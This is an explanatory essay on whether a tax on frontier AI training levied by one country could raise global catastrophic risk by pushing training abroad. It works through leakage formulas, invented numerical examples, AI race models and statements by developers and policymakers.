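# Risk leakage from a one-country AI tax: when training that moves abroad raises global danger

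## What a one-country AI tax is and what leakage means

A one-country AI tax is a tax that one country, or a small group of countries, levies on frontier training or its risk while other countries do not. Frontier training means training the most capable general AI models of the day, or models close to them. The tax is meant to lower global catastrophic risk, which is the probability that AI causes worldwide harm because it escapes human control or people misuse it. A government can tax only activity within its jurisdiction, but a catastrophe could start anywhere and reach everyone, so a tax can work as intended at home and still leave the world in more danger.

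As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the tax leads developers in the taxing country to give up 100 units of training, each carrying one unit of catastrophic risk. Developers elsewhere then add 60 units, but they test their models less and secure them less well, so each unit carries two units of risk.

| | Change in training | Risk per unit | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxing country | −100 | 1 | −100 |
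| Rest of the world | +60 | 2 | +120 |
| World | −40 | | +20 |

The world does less training but faces more risk. If each foreign unit had carried 1.5 units of risk instead of two, risk abroad would have risen by 90 and the tax would have made the world slightly safer. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI, so the table only illustrates the arithmetic.

### Corrective taxation

A corrective tax is meant to change behaviour, whereas most taxes are meant to raise money. It charges people for harm that their activity does to others and that they would otherwise ignore. Economists call such harm an externality. Arthur Pigou set out the argument for taxing it in 1920, with examples such as factory smoke. In the textbook version, the charge equals the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others.

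Catastrophic risk fits the description. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that developers keep the gains from frontier models, while the risk falls on society at large and on future generations. A developer would also suffer in a catastrophe. The economist Gan (2026) allows for this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a model of three racing companies. Each company weighs only its own share, a third, of the danger that its speed adds. Even the coordinated outcome in that model counts only the companies' own losses, so a charge for the whole harm would have to include everyone else's as well.

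The difficulty is setting the rate. If a training run adds a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion (again, invented figures), the corrective charge is $100 million. An assessor who puts the chance at one in a hundred thousand arrives at $1 billion, and there is no record of past catastrophes to settle which assessor is right. Faivre and Cen describe the probability and the expected harm as inherently speculative. In practice, a government would choose the rate by judgement.

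Taxed companies can do less of the activity, switch to a substitute, or pass the cost on to customers, who then buy less. Faivre and Cen write that switching serves the purpose of the tax only if it lowers harm overall, rather than moving the harm to where the tax does not apply.

### What a government could tax

Compute, the chip time used to build and run models, is the easiest tax base to measure. Christoph (2026) notes in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that cloud companies already log and bill it by the hour. He also concedes that "compute is not harm", and a tax on all compute would fall on a great deal of ordinary use. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) defines a token tax as a surcharge at the point of sale on inference, which means running a finished model. That tax is too narrow, because it largely misses the training that produced the model.

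A tax on each call to a model may even encourage more dangerous training. The AI writer Zvi argues in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* that it pushes developers towards the most powerful model they can build, because each call has to be worth the tax. He would instead tax training runs, with a charge that rises faster than the size of the run. Sammet and Wale proposed a formula for such a tax at a hackathon when GPT-4 was new. The charge depends on the amount of training data and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and small models below a threshold are exempt. In their worked example, the tax on a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text is $1 billion, which is close to a ban because they put it at 200 times the cost of the training run.

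Tax offices are used to dealing with revenue and profit, but both are only loosely connected with danger. A reckless developer with no profits, for example, would pay nothing under a profit tax. Faivre and Cen suggest excess-profit taxes to address the risks of very large models, but acknowledge that these would not put a price on any particular dangerous act.

The remaining tax base, assessed risk, is the closest to the harm. Christoph proposes tradable permits for large training runs. Independent evaluations would set a multiplier, so a developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits per unit of compute than one with weak safeguards. A tax could use the same multiplier. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose using the existing tax code to give a credit for safety research and reclaim tax benefits from unsafe developers. All these schemes need an assessment that developers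 cannot game. Faivre and Cen doubt that benchmarks are enough, since a company may pass the test without changing the underlying risk much.

### Where proposals stand in late 2026

The tax debate of late 2026 is mostly not about catastrophic risk, and in the United States it focuses on data centres. Senator Ron Wyden has drafted an excise on their gross revenue, with the rate still undecided and a higher one for facilities that serve the largest cloud companies. Senator Ruben Gallego proposes 10 percent. Senator Bernie Moreno's bill would tax away the value of any state or local incentive. *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), a 20 November summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, covers these proposals and several plans to withdraw existing tax breaks, and presents none of them as a charge on catastrophic risk.

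The US proposals have economic motives. Wyden presented his plans in October as a way to secure wages and make data centres contribute fairly, in the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren wants an excise on data-centre energy use to offset rising power bills, according to Jacobs, in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*. Senator Bernie Sanders has a bill for a one-time tax, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Wyden's draft has the best institutional prospects because he will chair the Senate Finance Committee from 2027, but Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) treats the removal of tax breaks as more likely than the excise.

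Proposals outside the United States that spring were vaguer. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reported that governments were worried about losing jobs and payroll tax revenue. Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament, had called for a Europe-wide AI tax but admitted he did not know how to design it.

Probably no country taxes frontier training for the danger it poses. Neither Faivre and Cen nor Bloomberg Government names such a tax, but neither source is a search of the world's tax codes, and the evidence from abroad dates from May. The closest to an enacted AI tax in Faivre and Cen's survey is a levy on data-centre electricity that Virginia's lawmakers approved. Where governments have acted on frontier risk, they have used other means. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on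 Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, carries no penalties and puts no limit on speed.

Data-centre taxes still matter here because frontier training runs in data centres. Even if legislators justify such a tax by pointing to power bills, it raises the cost of training at home and could push some training abroad.

### Leakage, care and risk intensity

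Leakage is the part of a policy's effect that reappears where the policy does not apply. Faivre and Cen describe two ways an AI tax could weaken the country that imposes it. Companies that stay pay more to develop models, invest less and lose ground to foreign competitors. Companies that can move may shift data centres, model training, intellectual property or reported profits to places with lower taxes. This danger is greatest for taxes on domestic infrastructure or corporate income, and smaller for taxes on consumption, which is harder to relocate. They add that a small change in a tax can cause a large response, because relocating is a yes-or-no decision. They do not estimate how much would move, and their concern is national competitiveness, which is a separate question from whether the world ends up safer.

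Activity leakage is the rise in frontier training outside the taxing country divided by the fall inside it, as a percentage. Risk leakage is the rise in catastrophic risk from training outside the country divided by the fall in risk from training inside it. In the opening case, activity leakage is 60 percent and risk leakage is 120 percent. If risk leakage is above 100 percent, the tax has raised global risk.

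The gap between the two figures comes from care and risk intensity. Care is what a developer does to make its training and models safer: testing, security, safeguards and readiness to stop. Risk intensity is catastrophic risk per unit of training, and it rises with the model's capability and falls with the developer's care. (In the simplest case risk leakage is activity leakage multiplied by the ratio of risk intensity abroad to risk intensity at home.)

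Gan formalizes one way that capability and care combine. In his account, danger at any moment comes from using an AI model of a given capability and from pushing on to a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. He multiplies both by e^(−S), where S is the stock of safety knowledge. In his scenario, a year of safety research at the usual rate adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the danger at every later capability level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates for real companies, and safety knowledge is only one component of care. Still, with a multiplier of this kind, two developers with identical models and compute can pose very different risks.

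Whether displaced training behind the frontier adds risk, and how much, depends on the kind of danger. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models disaster as a result of developing the technology, with a risk that depends only on how far the leader has gone, so a follower's training is harmless until the follower takes the lead. A reader of Sammet and Wale argued, more mildly, that the first company to train a new generation of model adds more risk than the companies that follow, whereas each extra motorist does as much harm as the last. In Gan's model, by contrast, a catastrophe can begin at any of the racing companies. The leader-only assumption seems reasonable for some kinds of loss of control, but it fits misuse poorly, since a model some months behind the leader and without safeguards may be exactly what an attacker wants.

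### The contrast with carbon

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, but the emissions from making a tonne of steel vary with the furnace and fuel. Research on carbon leakage therefore already distinguishes the amount of production that moves abroad from the harm it causes. When production moves from a clean mill to a dirty one, emissions abroad can rise by more than the tonnage alone would suggest.

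In this comparison, frontier training corresponds to the steel and catastrophic risk to the carbon dioxide. Christoph uses a different mapping when he likens metering compute to measuring emissions at a smokestack. A regulator who meters compute learns how much training took place, which is closer to counting tonnes of steel.

An inspector can meter the carbon dioxide from a foreign mill or calculate it from the fuel, but can't measure the risk intensity of a training run this way because it depends on the developer's conduct. That includes which dangers the developer tests for, how well it protects the model from theft, and whether managers halt a run when something looks wrong. Outside evaluators can judge this conduct, but they need time and the developer's cooperation, and the developer can change it soon afterward without moving any chips.

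### How training moves

Training can escape a one-country tax by three routes. What separates them, for risk, is whose care governs the training afterwards.

The same developer can train at a foreign site, which is the natural response to a tax on electricity or computing at home. Faivre and Cen expect some companies to shop for low-tax locations in this way. The developer uses the same staff, tests and internal rules wherever the chips are, so it should take most of the same care. But the site may be less secure, and a different government has power over it. The US government already has its own reasons to discourage this. On 20 November 2026 President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on US companies that build AI data centres abroad, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, though he gave no details and had not yet told his own officials.

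A developer can avoid some AI taxes by moving its legal home to another country. This works against a tax that follows the company, such as a charge on every training run by a resident developer wherever the run takes place, but not against a tax on the training site. The people and chips may stay where they are, so anyone tracking only the location of data centres would miss the change. The developer could still become less careful if the old country's audit or reporting duties applied only to resident companies.

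Leakage can also happen without anyone relocating. Developers in the taxing country train less, and a foreign competitor picks up customers, chips or engineers and trains more. That competitor is the receiving developer, and its own standard of care applies, which may be much lower than the taxed developer's, or higher.

However, rivals need not expand when one company holds back. In Gan's model, the others also slow down, though by less, which would make activity leakage negative. He cautions that their response depends on how the prize is divided. Fudenberg and Koh similarly assume that a company gains proportionally at least as much from advancing when its rival is further along, so a rival that stops gives it no added reason to advance. Neither model lets rivals take over the chips and engineers that a company gives up, which would be a large part of how they expanded.

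## How risk leakage is calculated and when it passes 100 percent

Whether foreign developers expand, hold back or carry on as they were, the calculation takes the same form. The risk from training in any place is the amount of training there multiplied by its risk intensity. Risk leakage compares how that product changes abroad with how it changes at home:

Risk leakage = (r₂F₂ − r₁F₁) ÷ (h₁H₁ − h₂H₂)

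H is the amount of training in the taxing country and h is its risk intensity. F and r are the same two quantities for the rest of the world. Subscript 1 marks the values without the tax, and subscript 2 marks the values with it. Both sets of values are for the same year, rather than for a year before the tax and a year after it, because frontier training is growing anyway and a rise abroad counts as leakage only if the tax caused it.

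If the tax changes the amounts of training but leaves both intensities alone, the formula reduces to a product:

Risk leakage = k × activity leakage

The risk-intensity ratio, k, is r divided by h. The tax raises global risk when k is greater than 1 divided by activity leakage.

| Activity leakage | k at which risk leakage reaches 100 percent |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 |
| 25 percent | 4 |
| 40 percent | 2.5 |
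| 50 percent | 2 |
| 80 percent | 1.25 |

If activity leakage is 10 percent, risk leakage reaches 100 percent only when the added foreign training is ten times as dangerous per unit as the training given up at home. Even a poor estimate of this ratio, k, may therefore be enough to show that the tax helps. If activity leakage is 80 percent, the tax backfires once k exceeds 1.25. If foreign training falls along with training at home, activity leakage is negative and no value of k can bring risk leakage to 100 percent. For example, when one of Gan's three racing companies cuts research from 50 percent of its compute to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs to 35 percent.

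The product form comes from work on carbon. *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation* (Ritz, 2009) derives it for an industry in which only some companies pay for their emissions. The paper also corrects for regulated companies becoming cleaner, which makes emissions at home fall further and so lowers the leakage percentage. In its illustration for European steel, leakage is around 75 percent if the regulated mills respond only by making less steel, and perhaps 25 to 30 percent if they also cut emissions per tonne by about a fifth. The same kind of correction would apply to an AI tax that makes home developers more careful.

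Ritz holds the emissions intensity of the unregulated companies fixed, so carbon leaks only if production shifts to them. This is a reasonable assumption for a foreign steel mill, which doesn't change its furnace because a competitor has started paying a carbon price. It is less safe for AI, because a foreign developer that sees a chance to overtake may shorten its testing for everything it trains, including what it would have trained without the tax.

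### A base case

Suppose that without the tax, developers in the taxing country would do 100 units of training at a risk intensity of 1, and foreign developers would do 30 units at an intensity of 3. The tax cuts training at home by 20 units, and foreign developers add 8. All these numbers are invented.

| | Risk at home | Risk abroad | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tax | 100 × 1 = 100 | 30 × 3 = 90 | 190 |
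| With the tax | 80 × 1 = 80 | 38 × 3 = 114 | 194 |
| With the tax, and foreign developers in a hurry | 80 × 1 = 80 | 38 × 3.15 = 119.7 | 199.7 |

Activity leakage is 8 divided by 20, or 40 percent. The ratio k is 3, above the break-even value of 2.5, so risk leakage is 24 divided by 20, or 120 percent. The world does 12 fewer units of training but is slightly less safe.

In the last row, hurry raises the intensity of all foreign training by 5 percent. Risk abroad then rises by 29.7 units instead of 24, so risk leakage is 148.5 percent. Most of the extra 5.7 units comes from the 30 units of training that foreign developers would have done anyway. Even if no training were added abroad, hurry would produce risk leakage of 22.5 percent, which anyone watching only for new foreign data centres would miss.

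A percentage above 100 shows that global risk rises, but not by how much. In the second row it rises by 4 units from 190, or about 2 percent, and with hurry it rises by about 5 percent. The percentage also becomes erratic when risk at home hardly falls. Suppose the taxed developers recover the cost by cutting safety staff, so that intensity at home rises by 5 percent. Risk at home then falls by 16 units instead of 20, and the same 24 units abroad amount to leakage of 150 percent. If intensity at home rose by 25 percent, risk there would not fall at all and the percentage would be undefined. Comparing world totals is better in cases like these.

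### Whose training the ratio describes

The ratio k compares the training that the tax adds abroad with the training that it removes at home. National averages can be a poor guide to either. Suppose that in the base case, a careless company does 20 of the 30 units of foreign training at an intensity of 4, and a careful one does the other 10 at an intensity of 1. The average intensity is still 3, but risk leakage is 40 percent if the careful company adds all 8 new units and 160 percent if the careless one does.

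The same problem arises at home. The average intensity there may be 1, but the tax may mostly stop runs by less careful developers, whose intensity is 2. Risk at home then falls by 40 units, and the 24 units added abroad offset only 60 percent of that reduction.

To estimate leakage to a foreign country, it helps to know which of its developers have the money, chips and customers to grow when training in the taxing country shrinks. Regulators face a similar question with carbon. *Measuring Leakage Risk* studies subsidies meant to keep polluting industries from losing business to unregulated competitors. It ties the right subsidy to the emissions intensity of foreign production and to how strongly trade responds to the domestic policy.

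The value of k depends largely on how training escapes the tax. It should be close to 1 when a developer moves its own training run to a foreign site. Risk leakage could then pass 100 percent only if the developer trained more abroad than it gave up at home. That is possible if the foreign site is much cheaper, but it seems unlikely to be common.

The exception is a developer that was careful because the law at home required it. If its risk intensity doubles once audits and reporting duties no longer apply, k is 2, and the tax raises global risk when more than half of the lost training reappears abroad. This matters most for a developer that moves its legal home. If the tax falls on resident companies, H has to include all training by those companies, wherever the chips are. Otherwise, such a move would not be counted as leakage.

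A rival's risk intensity depends on both the capability of its models and the quality of its safeguards. If weaker models make its training half as dangerous and poor safeguards make it three times as dangerous, k is 1.5. k can also change over time, because capability and safety knowledge can grow at different speeds. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, simulates a leading country and a follower six months behind. Gan assumes that the follower's models carry no catastrophic risk until they can automate machine-learning engineering, and that its safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's. In that scenario, k for the follower starts at zero and later rises. If both countries began with the same safety knowledge, after a year of unequal learning the follower would be about 1.7 times as dangerous as the leader at the same capability.

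A real tax would probably cause several of these responses at once. Suppose 5 of the 8 units added abroad in the base case are the taxed developers' own runs at an intensity of 1.2, and rivals add the other 3 at an intensity of 3. Risk abroad rises by 15 units, and risk leakage is 75 percent. Activity leakage is still 40 percent, so two taxes with the same activity leakage can have risk leakage on opposite sides of 100 percent.

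### Whether risk adds up

All of these sums assume that each unit of training adds its own risk, whatever happens elsewhere. Large probabilities can't simply be added, because two independent dangers of 50 percent each make a combined danger of 75 percent. Hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens given that none has happened yet, can be added, so units of risk are best read as hazard totalled over time. The difference hardly matters for small probabilities.

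Gan's simulation adds hazards in this way, and he splits the resulting chance of catastrophe by the country where it would begin. This lets us calculate the risk leakage his scenario implies for several domestic rules. These rules limit how the leader develops AI instead of taxing it, but they raise the same problem because the follower faces no such limits.

| Rule in the leading country | Catastrophe begins with the leader | Begins with the follower | World | Implied risk leakage |
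|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (both race) | 67% | 13% | 80% | |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | 49% | 47% | 97% | 189% |
| Research must use older models | 51% | 36% | 87% | 144% |
| Research held to 5% of compute, safety raised to 25% | 11% | 31% | 41% | 32% |

(Rounding explains why some rows do not add up exactly.)

The follower receives no additional chips in this scenario. The ceiling and the older-models rule slow the leader late in the process, when models are most capable, so the follower catches up and spends longer at a dangerous level of capability. The limit on research compute spreads the delay over the whole period and comes with much more safety work, so it removes far more of the leader's own risk. The timing of a slowdown can therefore matter as much as its length, but the product of k and activity leakage does not account for timing.

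Two features push the leakage figures up. The calculation counts only the first catastrophe, so a safer leader leaves more time in which the follower could cause it. Gan also assumes, for these figures, that the first country to reach the final milestone ends the danger from the other one, perhaps by some defensive intervention, so slowing the leader can make the follower's danger last longer. When he instead assumes that each country's danger lasts until that country reaches the milestone itself, the chance of catastrophe is 99 percent both in a race and under the ceiling, so the ceiling no longer makes the world noticeably worse. The chance is 97 percent with the older-models rule and 86 percent with the limit on research. These very high numbers come from a scenario in which a leader at full speed has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe even with no rival, and Gan does not present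 them as estimates.

### If only the first developer matters

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) takes an older approach. It assumes that the first advanced AI will be so powerful that whoever builds it settles the outcome. Several teams compete, and the chance of disaster depends only on the winning team's precautions, so risks are not added up across teams.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to two countries deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. It assumes a 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, and treats a pause as the safest option. In one outcome, the leading country pauses for fear of catastrophe, while the country behind keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake. A one-country tax could create a milder version of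 that situation.

Under this assumption, what leaks is the chance of being first. If somebody eventually builds the system, the chances of all the developers sum to one, so any chance the taxed developers lose goes to others, and activity leakage is 100 percent. Risk leakage then exceeds 100 percent whenever k is above 1, and the 10 and 25 percent rows of the break-even table do not apply.

Suppose a careful developer's system would have a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a careless developer's system a 15 percent chance. If the careful developer has an 80 percent chance of being first, the total chance of disaster is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 4 + 3 = 7 percent. If a tax reduces its chance of being first to 50 percent, the total is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 15 = 2.5 + 7.5 = 10 percent. The careful developer's contribution has fallen by 1.5 percentage points and the careless developer's has risen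 by 4.5, so risk leakage is 4.5 ÷ 1.5, or 300 percent.

The tax may also delay the system, no matter who builds it, and the extra time for safety research could offset some of the added risk. To bring the total back from 10 percent to 7, the delay would have to cut both developers' chances of disaster by 30 percent. If the tax shifts the odds less, a smaller cut would be enough.

| Careful developer's chance of being first, with the tax | Total chance of disaster before any benefit from delay | Cut in both chances needed to break even |
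|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 7.5 percent | 7 percent |
| 70 percent | 8 percent | 12.5 percent |
| 60 percent | 9 percent | 22 percent |
| 50 percent | 10 percent | 30 percent |

The delay this requires depends on how fast safety research works. At the rate Gan assumes for a leading developer, a 30 percent cut takes about four months. If the careless developer learned only half as fast, as the follower does in his two-country scenario, it would take almost seven months to bring the total back to 7 percent. Both figures leave out the danger from models already in use during the delay. Gan includes it, and in his model delay only makes matters worse if safety research achieves nothing in the meantime.

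I would not rely on any of these durations, because nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces hazard, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) acknowledges.

 

The size of the shift in the odds is just as uncertain, and it depends on the lead. In Gan's two-country scenario, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from what the leader has already discovered, and that source runs out as the gap closes. A leader six months ahead therefore still finishes first even if it keeps only about 0.85 percent of its compute on research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If only the first developer mattered, a moderate tax on such a leader would not change the odds, and the delay would be a benefit with no added risk to offset it. But Gan fixes the follower's research programme in advance. A tax that also sent chips and engineers to the follower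 could shift the odds much more.

Sammet and Wale's reader took a position between the two extremes, holding that the first developer to reach a new level adds more risk than those that follow. The reader concluded that taxing models well behind the best would do little for safety, and suggested taxing only models above some fraction of the current leading model's size, such as 30 percent.

On this view, k depends on who is ahead. To illustrate, we can assume that one developer does all the foreign training in the base case, and that training behind the frontier carries a quarter of the risk it would carry at the frontier. While the foreign developer is behind, its intensity is 0.75 instead of 3, and risk leakage is 30 percent. If the tax lets it overtake, its 38 units carry their full risk and the 80 units left at home carry a quarter of theirs. Risk abroad rises by 91.5 units, risk at home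 falls by 80, and leakage rises to 114 percent. Under this assumption, a tax could look safe at every rate below the one at which the foreign developer overtakes.

Being first may also not be so decisive. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) raises the possibility that several developers reach advanced AI at about the same time, or that espionage and independent discovery prevent anyone from keeping it to themselves. A careful winner would then offer little protection against a careless runner-up, and the total risk would again be closer to the sum of the individual risks.

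*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises another possibility, that the least cautious developer determines the outcome. If any one of several developers can cause a catastrophe alone, the others cannot prevent it by being careful. A tax that slowed only careful developers would then remove almost no risk at home, so even a small increase in risk abroad could put risk leakage far above 100 percent. If the least cautious developer were in the taxing country, however, the tax could remove most of the danger.

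## The case that a one-country tax raises global risk

The argument that a one-country tax would backfire is that it slows the most careful developers and gives less careful ones an opportunity. Most people who make this argument were writing about a pause, a regulation or a company's own safety rules rather than a tax on frontier training. Some claim only that AI development would move elsewhere, which does not by itself make the world more dangerous.

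### Claims that training would move

In June 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, opposed taxes on computing power. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* argues that a US tax "would not hinder global AI development" and would only send investment and innovation elsewhere. Taken literally, this means activity leakage of about 100 percent. The tax would then raise global risk if the training added abroad were even slightly more dangerous than the training given up at home.

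ITIF doesn't draw this conclusion. It is concerned with US leadership, productivity and tax revenue, and it treats faster AI development as a benefit. Its evidence is that AI companies have begun to look at sites in Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as US politicians resist new data centres. This shows that companies have options abroad, but not how many would leave because of a tax. When a US company trains in Brazil, k should be close to 1, so the move would add little risk.

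OpenAI has warned of regulatory arbitrage, in which an activity shifts to wherever the rules are lightest. In a March 2025 submission to the US government, it described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google, in its own submission that month, described a global competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes both as examples of companies presenting regulation as a handicap in a race. These warnings are about which country will lead, and they support a claim about catastrophic risk only if the new leader would be less careful.

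### Claims that danger would rise

In 2023, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that pausing large training runs only in the West, while chip production continued, would have an ambiguous effect on global catastrophic risk. Chips would pile up during the pause, so development would go faster afterwards. The pause could also end up "driving AI development into laxer jurisdictions".

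A reader asked Christiano which jurisdictions were laxer, arguing that Silicon Valley is already close to the laxest place on Earth for technology companies. Christiano answered that once the West paused, any country that didn't would be much laxer. He agreed that no jurisdiction had rules that meaningfully reduced catastrophic risk, but thought the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom were the closest to having them.

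The two were using "lax" in different senses. A country without the tax is laxer in that training costs less there, but a lower cost doesn't make a training run more dangerous. The risk-intensity ratio rises only if developers there take less care. In 2023 a developer leaving the United States would have escaped very little safety law, so the reader had the stronger argument on this point.

Christiano's argument is stronger for later years. The country that hosts frontier training can regulate it once the danger becomes clearer, and he feared that a pause would shift development to places "less inclined to regulate risk". If a tax drove training abroad, that country's stricter rules might therefore not cover it when they came.

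He did expect a US pause to slow AI materially. He thought catch-up growth would recover part of the lost progress over the long term, but he did not know whether it would be 10, 50 or 90 percent. That recovery is not the same as activity leakage, because it includes training that the paused developers do later. He described himself as ambivalent, partly because he thought a year of pause would be worth much more later.

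*Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, a forum post, comes closer to the full risk-leakage argument. It lists the questions that decide whether slowing US developers is harmful, including how far behind foreign developers are, whether the United States can deny them chips, whether a US company could escape by moving, and how much safer the leading US companies are than the leading Chinese ones. The author's impression is that the US companies are a lot safer. The author gives this difference more weight than the harm of China controlling powerful AI, and concludes that the US government should probably avoid slowing its leading developers much, but would reconsider if foreign developers turned out to be further behind, or US developers less safe, than they seem. The post identifies the right quantities but offers no evidence on how far behind foreign developers are or how safe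 US developers are.

### Why Anthropic no longer pauses alone

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to promise to stop training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why, in the clearest statement by any developer that holding back while others continue can increase danger.

Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do. If one of them paused to put safeguards in place while others trained and released models without strong ones, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That would be risk leakage above 100 percent. Responsible developers would also lose their ability to do safety research, which adds a risk to the base case in the previous section. If other companies use the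 safety methods that a leading developer works out, losing that work makes all their training riskier, including training they would have done anyway.

Anthropic acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. A later version of the policy keeps the same wording. The claim is therefore a forecast, which Anthropic made while explaining why it had withdrawn a promise.

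It also had reasons unrelated to leakage. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the old policy discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly measures or even a pause. Anthropic's announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that the company had always expected some later safeguards, such as protection against misuse by governments, to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve.

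A company that pauses alone loses ground to all its competitors, whereas a national tax applies to every developer in the country. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Many of those competitors are American, so a US tax would slow them too. Anthropic also recommends that outside bodies govern all relevant frontier developers, and that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. Its argument against pausing alone therefore counts against a national tax only to the extent that foreign developers could take the place of American ones.

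In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He considers regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to do this. But he would slow down by no more than the lead US companies have over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. Beyond that point, he writes, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead", where CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party.

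So Amodei supports slowing down in one country, up to a limit. Suppose US developers are six months ahead of the nearest foreign developer. If a tax delays them by four months and affects no one else, they keep a two-month lead, and the tax stays within his limit. An eight-month delay would put the foreign developer two months ahead.

Being overtaken would be dangerous partly because the new leaders might be less careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they are willing or required to hold a model back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed. He also fears authoritarian control of AI for its own sake. That is a separate concern, because a tax could help authoritarian governments without raising catastrophic risk, or raise that risk without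 helping them.

### Commercial interests

Most of these statements come from companies with a lot of money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to go public, amid talk of a potential $30 trillion market. He doubts that the industry should police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* goes further and argues that Amodei's proposals would protect established companies because start-ups could not afford to comply.

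These critics object to a slowdown of the whole industry, which could help the current leader keep its place. Anthropic also benefits from its decision not to pause alone, since its old promise could have stopped it from training while others continued. OpenAI and Google had an equally direct interest in light regulation when they warned the government about foreign competition.

A company that sincerely feared careless competitors would say much the same things, so the companies' self-interest doesn't refute the argument. But none of them gives a figure for how much training would move or how much more dangerous it would become, so their statements are weak evidence about either amount.

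### How a shrinking lead affects care

Race models are a reason to expect more danger even if foreign developers are no more reckless than domestic ones. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's precautions matter, and each team can move faster by taking fewer of them.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first advanced AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level. For example, a team with a capability of 1.4 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.5. It loses to a team with a capability of 1.1 and a safety level of 0.4, which scores 0.7. The chance of disaster is then 60 percent. It would have been 10 percent if the more capable team had won.

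A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams' choices of safety level form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each team chooses the level that serves it best given what the others choose.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and the expected gain is that rise multiplied by s × e. But the team also becomes more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in n when there are n teams. The expected gain and expected loss balance when s = μ ÷ (e × n), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more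 enmity therefore make the winner less careful. A higher μ makes the winner more careful, because cutting corners then matters less relative to skill.

The table shows the chance of disaster that the formulas give when e is 1 and μ is 2. With those values, the largest possible gap in capability is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
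|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more information both add to the danger here, but not everywhere in the model. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, extra teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own.

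The last column matters most for a tax because it shows how a team's lead affects safety. When capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. If it chose a higher level, the second team would have reason to undercut it. If e is 1, a lead of 0.6 means a 40 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.2 means 80 percent. With a lead of 1 or more, the top team can choose full safety without being undercut.

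Suppose the leading team is in the taxing country, the second team is abroad, and the lead is 0.6. If the tax reduces the leader's capability by 0.2, the lead shrinks to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 60 percent. The foreign team still loses, and the whole increase comes from the taxed team dropping precautions to stay ahead.

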